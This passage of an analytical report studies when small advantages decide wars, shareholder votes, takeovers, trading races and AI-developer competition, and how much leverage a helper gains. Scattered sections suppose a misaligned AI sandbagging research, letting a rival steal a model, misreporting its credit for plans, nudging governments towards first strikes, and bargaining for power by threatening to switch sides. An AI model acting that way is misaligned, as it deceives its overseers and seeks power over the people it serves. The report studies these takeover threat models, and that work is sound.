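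A measure can predict badly for several reasons, and the effect of help depends on which one applies. If the sides are evenly matched, a little help makes a large difference. If the measure is bad, one side may be far ahead without the researcher knowing it, in which case a little help changes nothing. If chance decides most disputes, help slightly improves either side's odds but can't guarantee victory.

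Carroll and Kenkel did much better with the same data, so bad measurement explains a good part of the old ratio's failure. Many disputes were therefore more predictable than they seemed. Nobody knows how much of the remaining error is noise and how much comes from things the six figures leave out, such as training, leadership and allies. Disputes are also an imperfect guide to great-power war, because most end in stalemate with little or no fighting.

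### Equipment and the way armies use it

The six figures leave out how an army fights. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) describes theories of victory as stressing numbers, technology or force employment, which is the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses what it has. In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that scholars and governments pay too much attention to numbers and technology.

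By 1914, Biddle writes, firepower had become so lethal that it was suicidal for troops to cross open ground in masses. Later weapons mainly increased the distance at which exposure kills. Armies survived by developing what he calls the modern system. Soldiers use cover, spread out and move in small groups while others suppress the enemy with fire, and commanders defend in depth and hold back reserves.

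Suppose a weapon kills 20% of the soldiers it can see in an hour, and an improved version kills 30%. If an army of 1,000 exposes 800 soldiers, it loses 240 of them to the improved weapon instead of 160. If it exposes only 100, it loses 30 instead of 20. The same improvement kills 80 more soldiers in the first case but only 10 more in the second, so the advantage from better technology can depend heavily on how many soldiers the opponent exposes.

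*Transformation*, the Ashbrook Center's review of the book, lists Biddle's evidence as three battles that seem to favour the rival theories, a statistical analysis and computer simulations. In March 1918 the Germans broke through the British trenches with almost no tanks, after three years of mostly failed attacks of this kind. In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, the British had far more tanks and aircraft but failed to break out through a deep German defence. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had better equipment and lost very few soldiers, but the Iraqis had also prepared their positions badly. In Biddle's simulations of one tank battle from that war, American losses rose sharply when the Iraqis avoided those mistakes.

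These battles are better evidence about what decides battles than about what decides wars. Germany lost the First World War eight months after its breakthrough because its enemies could replace their losses and it could not. Good tactics are also easier to recognise once the result is known. Biddle reduced the risk of this hindsight bias by choosing hard cases, but three battles is a small sample.

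Reviewers differed over how strong Biddle's claim was. According to a 2005 review of *Military Power*, he meant that force employment matters about as much as numbers and technology. His main point is that technology's effect depends on how both armies fight, so he did not dismiss either one. Defence IQ's *Advanced ISR sensors and their impact on 'Military Power'* makes a more serious objection, that the battlefield has changed since he wrote. Drones and other sensors can now find soldiers who would once have been hidden. In the example, sensors that raised the number of exposed soldiers from 100 to 400 would increase the careful army's losses from 30 an hour to 120, more than any improvement in the weapon itself would.

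In Biddle's theory, AI could therefore help an army in two very different ways. It could find targets, which would weaken the protection that good tactics give, or it could help the army plan and train, which would improve its tactics. An army may not be able to use the second kind of help. The modern system requires junior officers to act on their own, and an autocratic government may not allow that, as the Washington Examiner's review of the book points out. An AI adviser cannot easily remove a ruler's fear of independent officers, though the ruler might trust the AI with decisions he would not leave to them.

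### Allied codebreaking

Ultra, the intelligence that Britain and its allies gained by breaking enemy ciphers in the Second World War, is probably the most closely studied technical edge in a great-power war. It resembles what an AI might supply because it was information, cost little compared with an army, and worked only through existing military forces.

In *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1992) describes how codebreaking affected the war. He had worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. In the four months to June 1941, German submarines sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month. Bletchley then broke the German navy's Enigma cipher, which let the Admiralty steer convoys around the submarines. Sinkings averaged 120,000 tons a month for the rest of the year. By one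 calculation, this saved about 350 ships.

In North Africa, the British learned from decrypted messages, known as Ultra, which supply ships to attack. Hinsley agreed with the British commander, Claude Auchinleck, that without Ultra the German general Erwin Rommel would have reached Cairo in the summer of 1942. That would make Ultra decisive in Egypt that summer. It was less important at El Alamein that autumn, when the British had about five times as many tanks and aircraft. In Crete in 1941, the defenders knew the German plan in detail but still lost the island.

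Hinsley rejected the idea that Ultra won the war. Britain survived until June 1941 with little benefit from it, the Soviet Union survived the German invasion, and once the United States joined them, the three were too strong for Germany. But he thought that without Ultra the Allies could not have landed in Normandy until 1946, because they would have had too few ships and taken longer to clear North Africa. In a later talk, Hinsley (1993) concluded that Ultra had shortened the war in Europe by at least two years and probably by four.

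In *The Battle of the Atlantic*, the military historian John Keegan (2007) thought the Allies could have won at sea without the codebreakers, although he granted that the codebreakers helped a good deal. He cited Clay Blair's count that submarines sank only 272 of the 43,526 ships that sailed in transatlantic convoys. More than 99% arrived, which he credited mostly to the merchant sailors and their escorts.

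The codebreakers helped to produce that figure, so it can't be used to show that they were unnecessary. Still, if all 350 ships that Ultra is supposed to have saved in 1941 had been sunk, more than 98% of ships would have arrived over the whole war. Hinsley could answer that those losses would have come within six months, when Britain was very short of ships. The average for a whole war can look comfortable even if a few months were nearly disastrous.

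Keegan argued more broadly in *Intelligence in War* that force counts for more than foreknowledge. Michael Warner replied in a review that no working historian of intelligence thinks otherwise. A Hoover Institution reviewer objected that Keegan's own cases can support the opposite conclusion. In the American Civil War, for example, Stonewall Jackson beat stronger forces as long as he knew more than they did. The reviewer also noted that if many factors contribute to every victory, it is hard to show that any one was the most important. But help can be decisive without being the most important factor.

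Hinsley's estimate that Ultra shortened the war by two to four years is less certain than his account of what Ultra did. Lobster's *The secret war* reports that the historian Max Hastings doubts it saved even two years. The atomic bomb is a particular problem for the estimate, because the United States had bombs ready in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered. When an audience member asked about this in 1993, Hinsley said that proper counterfactual history could not really take the bomb into account, but that the chance of the Allies using it on Germany would have been quite high. If the bomb had forced a German surrender, Ultra would have shortened the war by months rather than years.

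Hinsley and Keegan disagree less than they seem to, because Ultra could have shortened the war without deciding who won. Suppose the Allies had a 97% chance of winning with Ultra and a 94% chance without it. Ultra would have added only three percentage points, but if the war would otherwise have lasted two years longer, it saved millions of lives. Ultra was enormously useful, but it probably didn't decide the war as a whole.

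### Why long wars dilute an early edge

Ultra gave the Allies only an intermittent advantage. In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic submarines a more complex version of Enigma, and Bletchley could not read it until December. Rommel, meanwhile, spent the first half of 1942 reading the reports of the American military attaché in Cairo. By March 1943 Bletchley was reading the naval cipher again, but there were now so many submarines that convoys could no longer steer around them. The Allies needed more escorts, better radar and long-range aircraft to win.

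The British kept their edge for so long partly by hiding it. Before attacking a supply ship they knew about from a decrypted message, they arranged for an aircraft or submarine to be seen finding it. Hinsley said the enemy concluded that there were 400 British submarines in the Mediterranean, when there were 25. An army that suddenly started hitting hidden targets with the help of AI would need a similar cover story, or its enemy would start looking for a countermeasure.

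Even an edge that the enemy cannot counter may be overtaken by production. Suppose two sides start with 100 units each, and one side's units are 20% more effective. It adds 5 units a month, while its rival adds 10. Leaving losses aside, their strengths after *t* months are

1.2 × (100 + 5*t*)  and  100 + 10*t*

The side with better units starts ahead by 120 to 100. The two sides are level after five months, and after two years the side with better units is behind by 264 to 340. If its rival also copies or counters half of the remaining edge in quality every six months, the two are level in a little over three months.

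Japan began its war with the United States in December 1941 with excellent naval aircraft and torpedoes, and conquered most of South-East Asia within six months. In 1944 it built about 28,000 aircraft, while the United States built more than 96,000.

A short campaign gives the rival no time to adapt. Austria could not re-equip its infantry during the seven-week war of 1866. In 1940 Germany had no more tanks than its opponents, but it defeated France in six weeks by concentrating them and coordinating them better. France surrendered before its army could learn from this.

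An edge in production, by contrast, grows over time. If AI raised one side's military output by an extra 2% every month, that side would be producing 27% more after a year and 61% more after two. AI that improves targeting is therefore most likely to decide a short war, while AI that improves factories or research would matter more in a long one.

### The Taiwan war games

Planners often study a Chinese invasion of Taiwan as a possible short war between great powers. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes a war game of such an invasion, set in 2026 and run 24 times for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Most runs covered about three weeks of fighting. Fixed rules, based on past battles and weapons data, determined the results of the players' moves.

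| Assumptions | Results |
|---|---|
| Most likely values (three runs) | Two clear Chinese defeats and one stalemate leaning against China |
| Less favourable to Taiwan (most of the runs) | Three clear Chinese defeats and about a dozen stalemates, three of them leaning towards China |
| More favourable to Taiwan (two runs) | Two clear Chinese defeats |
| Taiwan fights alone (one run) | Chinese forces take the capital after ten weeks |
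| Japan stays neutral and American bombers cannot take part | Chinese victory |

The assumptions that reversed the result were mostly political. China won when the United States stayed out. It also won when both Japan refused to let American aircraft use its bases and the bombers were out of action. A two-week delay in American entry and a four-day delay in Taiwan's response each helped China considerably.

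Better fighter aircraft and better-trained pilots made little difference in the runs where the United States had them, because there was little air combat. Of the aircraft that the United States and its partners lost across the games, missiles destroyed about 90% on the ground.

Which US missiles could hit ships also mattered a great deal. The United States would have about 450 long-range missiles designed to hit ships, and it used them all within a week in every run with the most likely assumptions. It would also have about 3,650 similar missiles designed for targets on land. If these could also hit ships, the Chinese invasion fleet was soon destroyed; otherwise the war lasted longer. Budget documents cited by Cancian and colleagues suggest that part of the difference between the two missiles lies in their software. AI is good at improving software, so modest help from it could plausibly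 have a large effect here. But that effect was not decisive in the games, since China still didn't win when the only unfavourable assumption was that the land-attack missiles couldn't hit ships.

A technical edge mattered when it affected whatever limited one side, in this case China's ability to supply its troops by sea. A misaligned AI trying to decide the winner might achieve more by influencing a decision in Tokyo or Washington than by improving any weapon.

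The share of the 24 runs that China won doesn't measure its real chances, because the designers chose which assumptions to test and how often, and they built the scenario with a neutral Japan specifically to find out what China would need to win. Runs with the same rules also share the same mistakes, which can be large. Cancian and colleagues give the example of two American air-to-air missiles that tests before the Vietnam War suggested would hit 71% and 65% of the time, but that scored kills only 9% and 15% of the time in combat. An error of that size in an important rule could outweigh any advantage that AI is likely to add.

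The rules also limited what AI might change most. Each side could use a major cyberattack only once, with effects such as cutting the capacity of some Chinese ports by 20% for a few days, so the game is little help in judging a war in which AI makes cyberattacks much more powerful. The players also did not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China might also choose a blockade, which CSIS studied in a separate set of 26 games, introduced in *Report Launch*. A blockade could last for months, giving both sides more time to adapt.

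### Nuclear weapons as a limit

A country with nuclear weapons can lose a conventional war and still destroy its enemy's cities, so the winning side has a reason to stop before the loser becomes desperate. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, attacked each other with aircraft, missiles and drones for four days. India lost some fighter jets on the first night, and its missiles later hit Pakistani air bases. The ceasefire left the border unchanged.

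Suppose AI raises one side's chance of winning a conventional war from 50% to 70%, but the enemy responds to defeat with nuclear weapons a quarter of the time, and then nobody wins. The side's chance of victory then rises from 37.5% to 52.5%, a gain of 15 points instead of 20. The chance of nuclear war also rises, from 12.5% to 17.5%. If the enemy would always use nuclear weapons rather than accept defeat, AI would not improve the side's chance of victory at all. A nuclear response is most likely when the loser's survival is at stake. It is less likely in a war over an island or a border province, so a conventional edge could still decide such a war.

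A technical edge could overcome this limit if it let one side destroy or disable the other's nuclear forces before they could retaliate, but the attack would have to be nearly perfect. The table assumes that a country has 200 nuclear weapons in separate places and that an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
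|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

Missile defences could stop some of the surviving missiles. But if ten survive and the defences have a 70% chance of stopping each one, three get through on average, and the chance of stopping all ten is under 3%.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state with sole control of a vastly more capable AI could threaten the survival of its rivals, including nuclear powers. They expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeds. AI might threaten nuclear forces by finding submarines and mobile launchers in large amounts of sensor data, improving missile defences, or breaking into the systems leaders use to order a launch. The last possibility is the hardest to dismiss, because one flaw might disable many weapons at once. An attacker would then not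 need to find every weapon separately, and the chances in the table would no longer be independent.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani disagreed in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), doubting that AI would soon give any government confidence that it could escape retaliation. Better analysis cannot find a submarine if the sea blocks the signals that sensors need. Defenders can also use AI, add decoys, move their launchers more often or build more weapons. An attacker also cannot rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy, so a leader would have to risk several cities on an untried plan.

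The argument for caution is stronger for the next few years, because finding every submarine requires sensors and ships that take years to build, however good the software is. It is weaker if AI speeds up research and manufacturing so much that one state gets several years ahead. A government that believes its weapons will soon be vulnerable may also put them on higher alert or strike first, before its rival has the capability to threaten them. A misaligned AI advising a government could encourage that belief without improving anybody's weapons.

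### AI in present wars

The war in Ukraine has produced the best evidence of how AI affects fighting between two large modern armies. Both sides jam the radio links that pilots use to steer drones, so some drones now carry software that recognises a target and steers towards it after the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, 100 drones would score about 75 hits instead of 15, which would otherwise take about 500 drones.

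An improvement that large in one weapon did not change the war to a similar degree. Russia took less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2025, and Ukraine did not drive it back. Only some drones had the software, and Russia was developing its own. Both armies also found that they could steer drones through long glass fibres, which are cheap, need no AI and cannot be jammed. AI may still have kept Ukraine from losing more ground, but nobody can measure how much more.

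American forces also used AI to help choose targets in the war with Iran in 2026. The United States had far stronger air power than Iran, so the speed of its strikes is weak evidence of what the same software would do against an equally strong opponent.

Commanders may find AI's help with planning even harder to assess than its help with targeting. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, points out that the best available plan can still fail, and that a plan based on bad reasoning can succeed. A general can count drone hits but cannot rerun a campaign without the AI's advice. An AI that planned a victory could therefore claim more credit than it deserved, and one that deliberately gave slightly worse advice could blame the result on the enemy.

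## Which corporate battles turn on a small advantage

Corporate battles leave better records than wars, because companies count shareholders' votes and stock exchanges log orders to the microsecond. These records show that few shareholder votes are close, and that managers win most of the close ones. Takeovers usually go to whoever can pay the most. Races between high-speed traders are extremely close, but each is worth very little.

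### How often shareholder votes are close

Shareholders of American companies vote at an annual meeting, normally with one vote per share. Most proposals come from management, for example plans to pay executives in shares, and nearly all pass. *Management (of) Proposals* (Babenko, Choi and Sen, 2022) covers 26,981 management proposals from 2003 to 2015, excluding routine matters such as the choice of auditors, and 97% of them passed. *Management Always Wins the Close Ones* (Listokin, 2008) uses records from 1997 to 2004. Where only votes cast counted, about 6.5% of management proposals finished within 10 percentage points of the level needed to pass.

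Shareholders can also make proposals, usually as non-binding advice to the board. *The Vote Is Cast* (Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe, 2012) covers 3,984 such proposals on how companies are run, from 1997 to 2007. The closest votes were on removing defences against takeovers. These proposals won 51% support on average, compared with 23% for proposals on executives' pay. Of the proposals to remove takeover defences, 35% finished within 10 points of the threshold, which means a margin of up to 20 points between the two sides. Nearly half of US House races are that close.

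Most shareholder proposals are still far from passing. Boardroom Alpha (2025), a data company, looked at just under 300 of them in 2025 and found very low support for everything except measures on good governance.

### Who wins the close ones

Management narrowly wins far more votes on its proposals than it narrowly loses, though luck alone would make the two about equal. In Listokin's data, 100 management proposals passed with 50–53% of the vote and only 15 failed with 47–50%. The odds against this happening by chance are more than a billion to one. Babenko and colleagues found that narrow wins outnumbered narrow defeats by about 3.5 to 1 in the later period. If the two would otherwise have been equal, management must have turned 56% of its narrow defeats into victories. Babenko and colleagues' own, more careful estimate is about 65%.

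Managers can influence a close vote because they see the count while voting is still open. Broadridge, the company that collects most of the votes, gives them running totals that their opponents seldom get. Managers can then telephone shareholders who are likely to support them, or postpone the vote. In May 2009, Jarden Corporation postponed a vote on a pay plan by a week, and the plan then passed by less than 0.3%. Across all companies, the gap between narrow wins and narrow defeats was about twice as large when the agenda included a proposal to adjourn the meeting.

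The law limits what managers can do to win a shareholder vote. Listokin describes a case in which the managers of Peerless Systems adjourned a vote they were about to lose, contacted friendly shareholders and won. A Delaware court held that this breached their duty to shareholders unless they had a compelling justification.

Researchers disagree about whether shareholders' own proposals show the same pattern. Cuñat and colleagues found no jump at the threshold and treated narrow results as close to random. Bach and Metzger, in *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?* (2019), found that management won a disproportionate share of close votes on these proposals too from 2003 to 2016. In an earlier version, *Are Shareholder Votes Rigged?* (2016), they counted about 75% more proposals with 49–50% of the vote than with 50–51%. They estimated that about 11% of proposals that failed by less than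 10 points would have passed without management's influence.

Bach and Metzger found no such gap before 2003, when companies ignored most of the proposals that passed, so managers had little reason to fight them. They say this explains the smooth results in the older study, because they place most of its data in that period. But by Cuñat and colleagues' own count, 57% of their proposals date from 2003 or later. A better explanation, from the 2016 version, is that most of the interference happened from 2007 onwards, just as the older data end.

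A narrow result in a shareholder vote is poor evidence that the two sides were evenly matched, because management may have been losing, seen this in time and found just enough votes. Unlike someone helping a campaign in a public election, a company's managers know before the count which votes they are about to lose and by how much, so the same amount of help is much more likely to change the result.

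AI would make canvassing shareholders cheaper. Canvassing firms commonly charge $4.50 to $6.50 for each additional phone call, according to Babenko and colleagues, whereas an AI can hold a conversation for a few cents. Managers who already win most of the close votes have limited room to improve, though. Their opponents have more to gain, but without the running vote totals they often wouldn't know when or where to use AI.

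### Procter & Gamble in 2017

In a proxy fight, an outside investor asks shareholders to elect its own candidate to the board, and both sides usually see the running vote totals. In 2017 Nelson Peltz, who runs the fund Trian, sought a seat on the board of the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. His closest rival was Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico who was already on the board. Fox Business' *Procter & Gamble Says Peltz Has Lost Bid for Board Seat* reports that the two sides spent at least $60 million.

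The company declared victory on 10 October, the day of the meeting, but Fortune (2017) pointed out that the company's tally relied on half a dozen estimates and assumptions about votes it had not yet seen. Peltz said the result was too close to call. Fortune reports that his own advisers had put him 175 million votes ahead that morning, before counting about 200 million shares belonging to the company and its employees.

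Of the three later counts in the table, the first comes from Procter & Gamble's *Form 8-K* (2017) and the last from its amendment, *Form 8-K/A* (2017). The middle one comes from *P&G Says Still Reviewing Razor-Thin Proxy Vote* (Terlep and Benoit, 2017).

| Count | Leader | Margin in votes |
|---|---|---|
| Company's estimate, October | Zedillo | 6,151,417 |
| Independent inspector's first count, November | Peltz | 42,780 |
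| Inspector's certified count, December | Zedillo | 498,312 |

Shareholders cast nearly 2 billion votes. If the owners of about 250,000 shares had chosen Peltz instead of Zedillo, Peltz would have won the certified count. Those shares were about 0.01% of the company, worth roughly $23 million at the time.

The certified count differed from the previous count by 541,092 votes, which was more than the certified margin. In *Trian Talks Proxy Plumbing After Peltz's P&G War* (Orol, 2018), Trian's chief legal officer, Brian Schorr, described the reasons. The two sides had mailed more than a dozen sets of voting cards between them, and only each shareholder's latest-dated card counted. Lawyers went through about 100,000 cards. Some brokers had submitted votes for shares they had lent out and no longer held. Schorr's side lost the certified count, but Procter & Gamble's lawyers had to work from the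 same records. Listokin cites a Delaware lawyer who went further and said that nobody can verify who won a contest closer than 55% to 45%.

An AI that could match cards to owners and spot double votes might well have found a few hundred thousand disputed votes, so this is one of the rare contests that modest help with paperwork could have decided. But reversing the result would have changed less than it seems, because Peltz joined the board despite losing. On the day the result was certified, Procter & Gamble enlarged its board from 11 to 13 directors and gave him one of the new seats. If the count had been reversed, Zedillo would have lost his place unless the company had made room for him in the same way. Peltz probably got his seat because the vote was close, since a board that had won by 20 points would have had little reason to invite him. Help that only narrowed his defeat could therefore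 have been valuable to him.

### Takeovers and the power to pay

Shareholders also choose the winner of many takeover battles, but their choice is usually easier. Most want the highest price they can be sure of receiving. A bidder therefore needs enough money, committed lenders, and a deal that regulators will allow. It also has to get past the target's board, which can resist with a poison pill. The pill lets the other shareholders buy new shares at a discount if one bidder acquires too many. If the bidder sues, a judge decides whether the board may keep the pill.

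The battle for Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of HBO and CNN, was decided mainly by price and financing. In December 2025 Netflix agreed to buy Warner's studios and streaming business for $27.75 a share. Paramount then offered shareholders $30 a share in cash for the whole company, including the cable channels that Netflix didn't want. Warner's board rejected this and questioned the financing, so the billionaire Larry Ellison, whose son runs Paramount, personally guaranteed $40.4 billion. In February 2026 Paramount raised its offer to $31 and agreed to cover the $2.8 billion that Warner would owe Netflix for cancelling their deal. The board preferred the new offer, and Netflix declined to match it.

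Better analysis could have helped Warner's shareholders value the cable channels, which they would have kept under the Netflix deal. Paramount's $30 was the better price only if the channels were worth less than $2.25 a share. The two sides disagreed about that value, and an AI with a more accurate estimate could have told shareholders which offer to prefer. But Warner had about 2.5 billion shares, so each extra dollar per share cost a bidder about $2.5 billion, which no analysis could supply. Good advice can also make a bidder lose, by showing that the target isn't worth the rival's offer.

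An AI might instead have worked out, or stolen, the highest price Netflix was willing to pay. Knowing that price would mostly have saved Paramount money, and would have changed the winner only if Paramount would otherwise have stopped bidding too early.

### AI in votes and deals

Some large investors have begun to use AI to decide how to vote their shares. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management arm said it would stop using proxy advisers, firms that recommend how investors should vote, for its American shares. It planned to use an in-house AI system called Proxy IQ to analyse data from more than 3,000 company meetings and advise its portfolio managers. Glass Lewis, one of the two main proxy advisers, had already announced that in 2027 it would replace its standard recommendations with advice tailored to each client, with help from AI.

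These announcements describe how investors prepare to vote, but they don't show that AI has changed any result. Still, an AI advising an investor wouldn't have to find voters willing to talk to it, as a political chatbot would, because the investor has asked for its advice. A single institution may also own several per cent of a company.

Suppose that investors with 3% of the votes rely on the same AI, and it persuades them all to switch to management's side. That three-point gain would have been enough to pass the 15 management proposals that failed with 47–50% of the vote in Listokin's eight years of data. If the AI had turned the same investors against management, it could have defeated up to 100 proposals, all those that passed with 50–53%. The real number would be lower, because managers often find replacement votes.

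When companies discuss using AI in deals, they mostly talk about saving labour. David Solomon, the head of Goldman Sachs, said in January 2025 that AI could draft 95% of the prospectus for a stock-market listing in minutes, a job that had once taken six people two weeks. He said the last 5% now mattered more because the rest had become a commodity. By the same reasoning, if every bidder's bank in a takeover battle can read thousands of contracts overnight, that gives no bidder an advantage, and the remaining work matters more.

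### Races between traders

Being slightly faster is decisive in high-frequency trading, where computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. When news changes what a share is worth, offers at the old price stay on the exchange for an instant. The firms that posted them try to cancel them, while other traders try to accept them first. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that because the exchange handles each order when it arrives, the first trader to reach it can take the out-of-date offer.

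Ordinary market data show only who won. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2021), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill also obtained the London Stock Exchange's records of failed orders, which let them identify the losers. The sample contained 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

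In the study, traders raced each other about once a minute in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies, or roughly 50,000 times a day in total. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), in which light travels at most three kilometres. They made up about 20% of all trading, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

An average race was worth about half a tick. A tick is the smallest step by which a price can move, so if it is a penny, a winner who takes 1,000 shares gains £5. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that these gains add up to about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. They also calculate that without the races, the cost of liquidity, which investors pay when they trade, would fall by 17%.

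A language model that takes one second to answer is about 100,000 times too slow to take part in these races. AI can help only beforehand, for instance by designing faster chips or predicting which way prices will move. An improvement of a few microseconds could then decide thousands of races a day, until the other firms matched it. The data are more than ten years old, so the times have probably changed, but order of arrival at a single exchange's computer still decides who wins, as *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) points out.

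### Why a few weeks' lead is often worth little

A company that launches a product six weeks before its rival has a far longer lead than any trader, but usually gains much less from it, because customers go on buying for years and can change their minds. On an exchange, the first trader to act takes the whole profit. If a product sells steadily for five years, a six-week head start accounts for about 2% of its sales. The rival may also learn from the first company's mistakes. Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder about a year before the competing VHS format appeared, but still lost, partly because VHS tapes could record for longer.

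The law can make a product race more like a trading race. Most patent offices give a patent to the first inventor to apply, so a single day can matter. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who were both working on the telephone, filed papers with the US patent office on the same day in 1876, and Bell got the patent.

A lead can also grow without legal protection if success makes further success easier. People join the messaging service that their friends already use, and a factory's costs tend to fall as its workers gain experience. In such a market, a lead of a few weeks can matter a great deal if customers are about to settle on one product, but it matters little if they can easily switch.

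### Leads between AI developers

AI developers compete for customers who can often switch easily, since a business may need to change only a small part of its software to use another company's model. Technical leads have also been short. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, stayed ahead of its rivals for about a year. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a roughly comparable model four months later. In late 2026, the best models that anyone can download are still only some months behind the best models that companies sell access to but don't release.

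Comparisons of released models can understate the gap between developers, because the leading developers have stronger models they have not released. These comparisons can also overstate the commercial value of a lead. ChatGPT, for example, has kept an enormous audience through periods when a rival's model did better on tests.

The lead could matter much more if it compounds. Developers already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation, so the company with the best AI may also improve it fastest. Suppose a company is three months ahead, and its better AI lengthens that lead by 5% each month. After a year it is 5.4 months ahead. If its rivals also close 10% of the gap each month by copying its methods and hiring its staff, the lead instead shrinks to 1.6 months. An outsider who knows only that the lead is three months today can't tell whether it is growing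 or shrinking.

A misaligned AI inside the leading company could influence both rates by doing research slightly badly or by letting a rival steal the company's best model, as Agent-4 does in the fictional scenario. If research compounds, a small change made early would have a larger effect than the same change later and would be harder to notice.

### How the prize compares with control of a state

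Most of what people win in corporate battles is small compared with control of a government. A company has no army and cannot tax people or make laws, and a court can order it to undo its actions. Winning a shareholder vote is worth even less. Cuñat and colleagues estimated that adopting one governance proposal raised a company's value by 2.8%, and Peltz's board seat gave him one of 13 votes.

A company might be useful to a misaligned AI because managers can often give the AI computing power, money and less supervision without asking voters or changing a law. A developer of advanced AI would be the most useful, because the people who control the company decide whether to give its models more freedom or shut them down. If one developer gained a large enough lead, its AI might even help someone seize a state.

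In the best-known struggle over such a company, four of the six members of OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. If one of the four had refused, the board would have split three to three, so an AI that persuaded one director beforehand might have prevented the dismissal. But Altman was back within five days anyway, because the employees, like the undecided officers in a coup, could make the board's decision unworkable by acting together. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman signed it too.

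## Whether a helper must be pivotal to gain leverage

An AI that persuaded one of OpenAI's directors to keep Sam Altman would have been pivotal, but it would have spared him less than a week away from his job. So it would have had little leverage over him, meaning it could have obtained little by offering help or threatening to withdraw it.

### What help is worth to a side

A side that judges its chances correctly will pay no more for help than the gain in win probability multiplied by the value of the prize. If the prize is worth 100 and the help raises the chance of winning from 50% to 57%, the help is worth 7. If free help from another source would raise the chance to 56%, the first helper can charge only 1. If the other source charges 4 instead, the first helper can charge up to 5.

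How hard a helper is to replace can matter more to its leverage than how likely it is to be decisive. Suppose two sides are evenly matched and winning is worth 100 to each. A helper that changes the result only about 7 times in 100 is worth about 7 to the side it helps, and it can charge that full amount if nobody else can do its work. A helper that makes victory certain is worth 50, but it can charge almost nothing if several others offer the same service.

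Another model could easily do much of the work AI does today, because several companies sell models of similar quality. An AI has more leverage if it knows a side's secrets, already runs its systems, or will do something illegal that other models refuse.

These prices assume that the helper stays out of the contest if the side turns it down. If it would instead join the rival and be equally useful there, turning it down would cut the side's chance of winning to 43%. Hiring the helper then raises that chance by 14 points, so the side should pay up to 14. But if each side can get the slightly weaker substitute, hiring the helper adds only about 2 points.

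Some rewards that an AI might want, such as control of government computers, become available only after victory. A side can promise more of these because it owes nothing if it loses. If help raises its chance of winning from *p* to *q*, the largest share of the prize it can promise without leaving itself worse off is 1 − *p*/*q*. The table gives this share for help that multiplies the odds by the same factor as in the example.

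| Chance without help | Chance with help | Value of the help (prize = 100) | Largest share to promise on victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.3% | 2.3 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 57.0% | 7.0 | 12% |
| 10% | 12.8% | 2.8 | 22% |
| 3% | 3.9% | 0.9 | 24% |

The side with a 3% chance of winning would give up almost a quarter of the prize for help that adds less than one percentage point to that chance. But it would win and hand over that share only about 4% of the time, so the helper's average reward would be just 0.9% of the prize. An AI that wanted the highest average reward would do best by helping an evenly matched side. One that wanted a large share of power, and could tolerate many failures, might prefer a side that is unlikely to win.

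### Why being pivotal matters

A helper's threat to change sides should worry a side only if the change could make that side lose. A candidate who knows she is 1,000 votes ahead can ignore the threat if the change would shift the margin by 400 votes, but not if it would shift it by 1,500.

Real candidates don't know their margin in advance, so even the helper worth 400 votes has some chance of being pivotal, especially in a close contest. If a side starts with a 50% chance of winning, the helper in the first example can move that chance to between 43% and 57% by choosing whom to help. If the side starts at 95%, the same helper can move it only to between about 93.5% and 96.2%.

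Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, modelled an interest group that can reward a candidate and threaten to fund her opponent. Suppose the group gives the stronger candidate $2,000 and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she doesn't support its policy. It can then get as much support from her as a $12,000 gift would buy. The weaker candidate has a reason to cooperate too, because the group could raise its gift to the stronger one from $2,000 to $10,000, a threat worth another $8,000 to the group.

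An interest group may not have to pay at all in a very close race. *Political Threats and Patterns of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan 2004), an earlier version of the paper, found that both candidates then support the group and neither receives any money. They would be better off if both refused, but a candidate who refused alone would be worse off. An AI that could help either of two evenly matched sides might likewise obtain concessions from both without helping either.

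In US House elections from 1984 to 1990, interest groups without a party allegiance gave mainly to candidates who won easily. This fits the model, since a group that can rely on threats in close races can spend its money elsewhere. But the groups may instead have wanted good relations with whoever was going to hold office.

The model could also explain why donations are so small compared with the favours they supposedly buy. The sugar industry's political committees gave $2.8 million over a two-year election cycle, while government auditors estimated that the sugar programme brought the industry more than $1 billion in 1998. But many studies find that donations have no effect on how members of Congress vote, so donations may be small because they achieve little.

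Coalition governments offer a rough test of whether pivotal helpers get more. In a parliament of 100 seats where two parties have 45 each and a third has 10, any two parties have a majority, so the small party is as pivotal as the large ones. If being pivotal were all that mattered, the small party would get half the ministries in a coalition with a large one.

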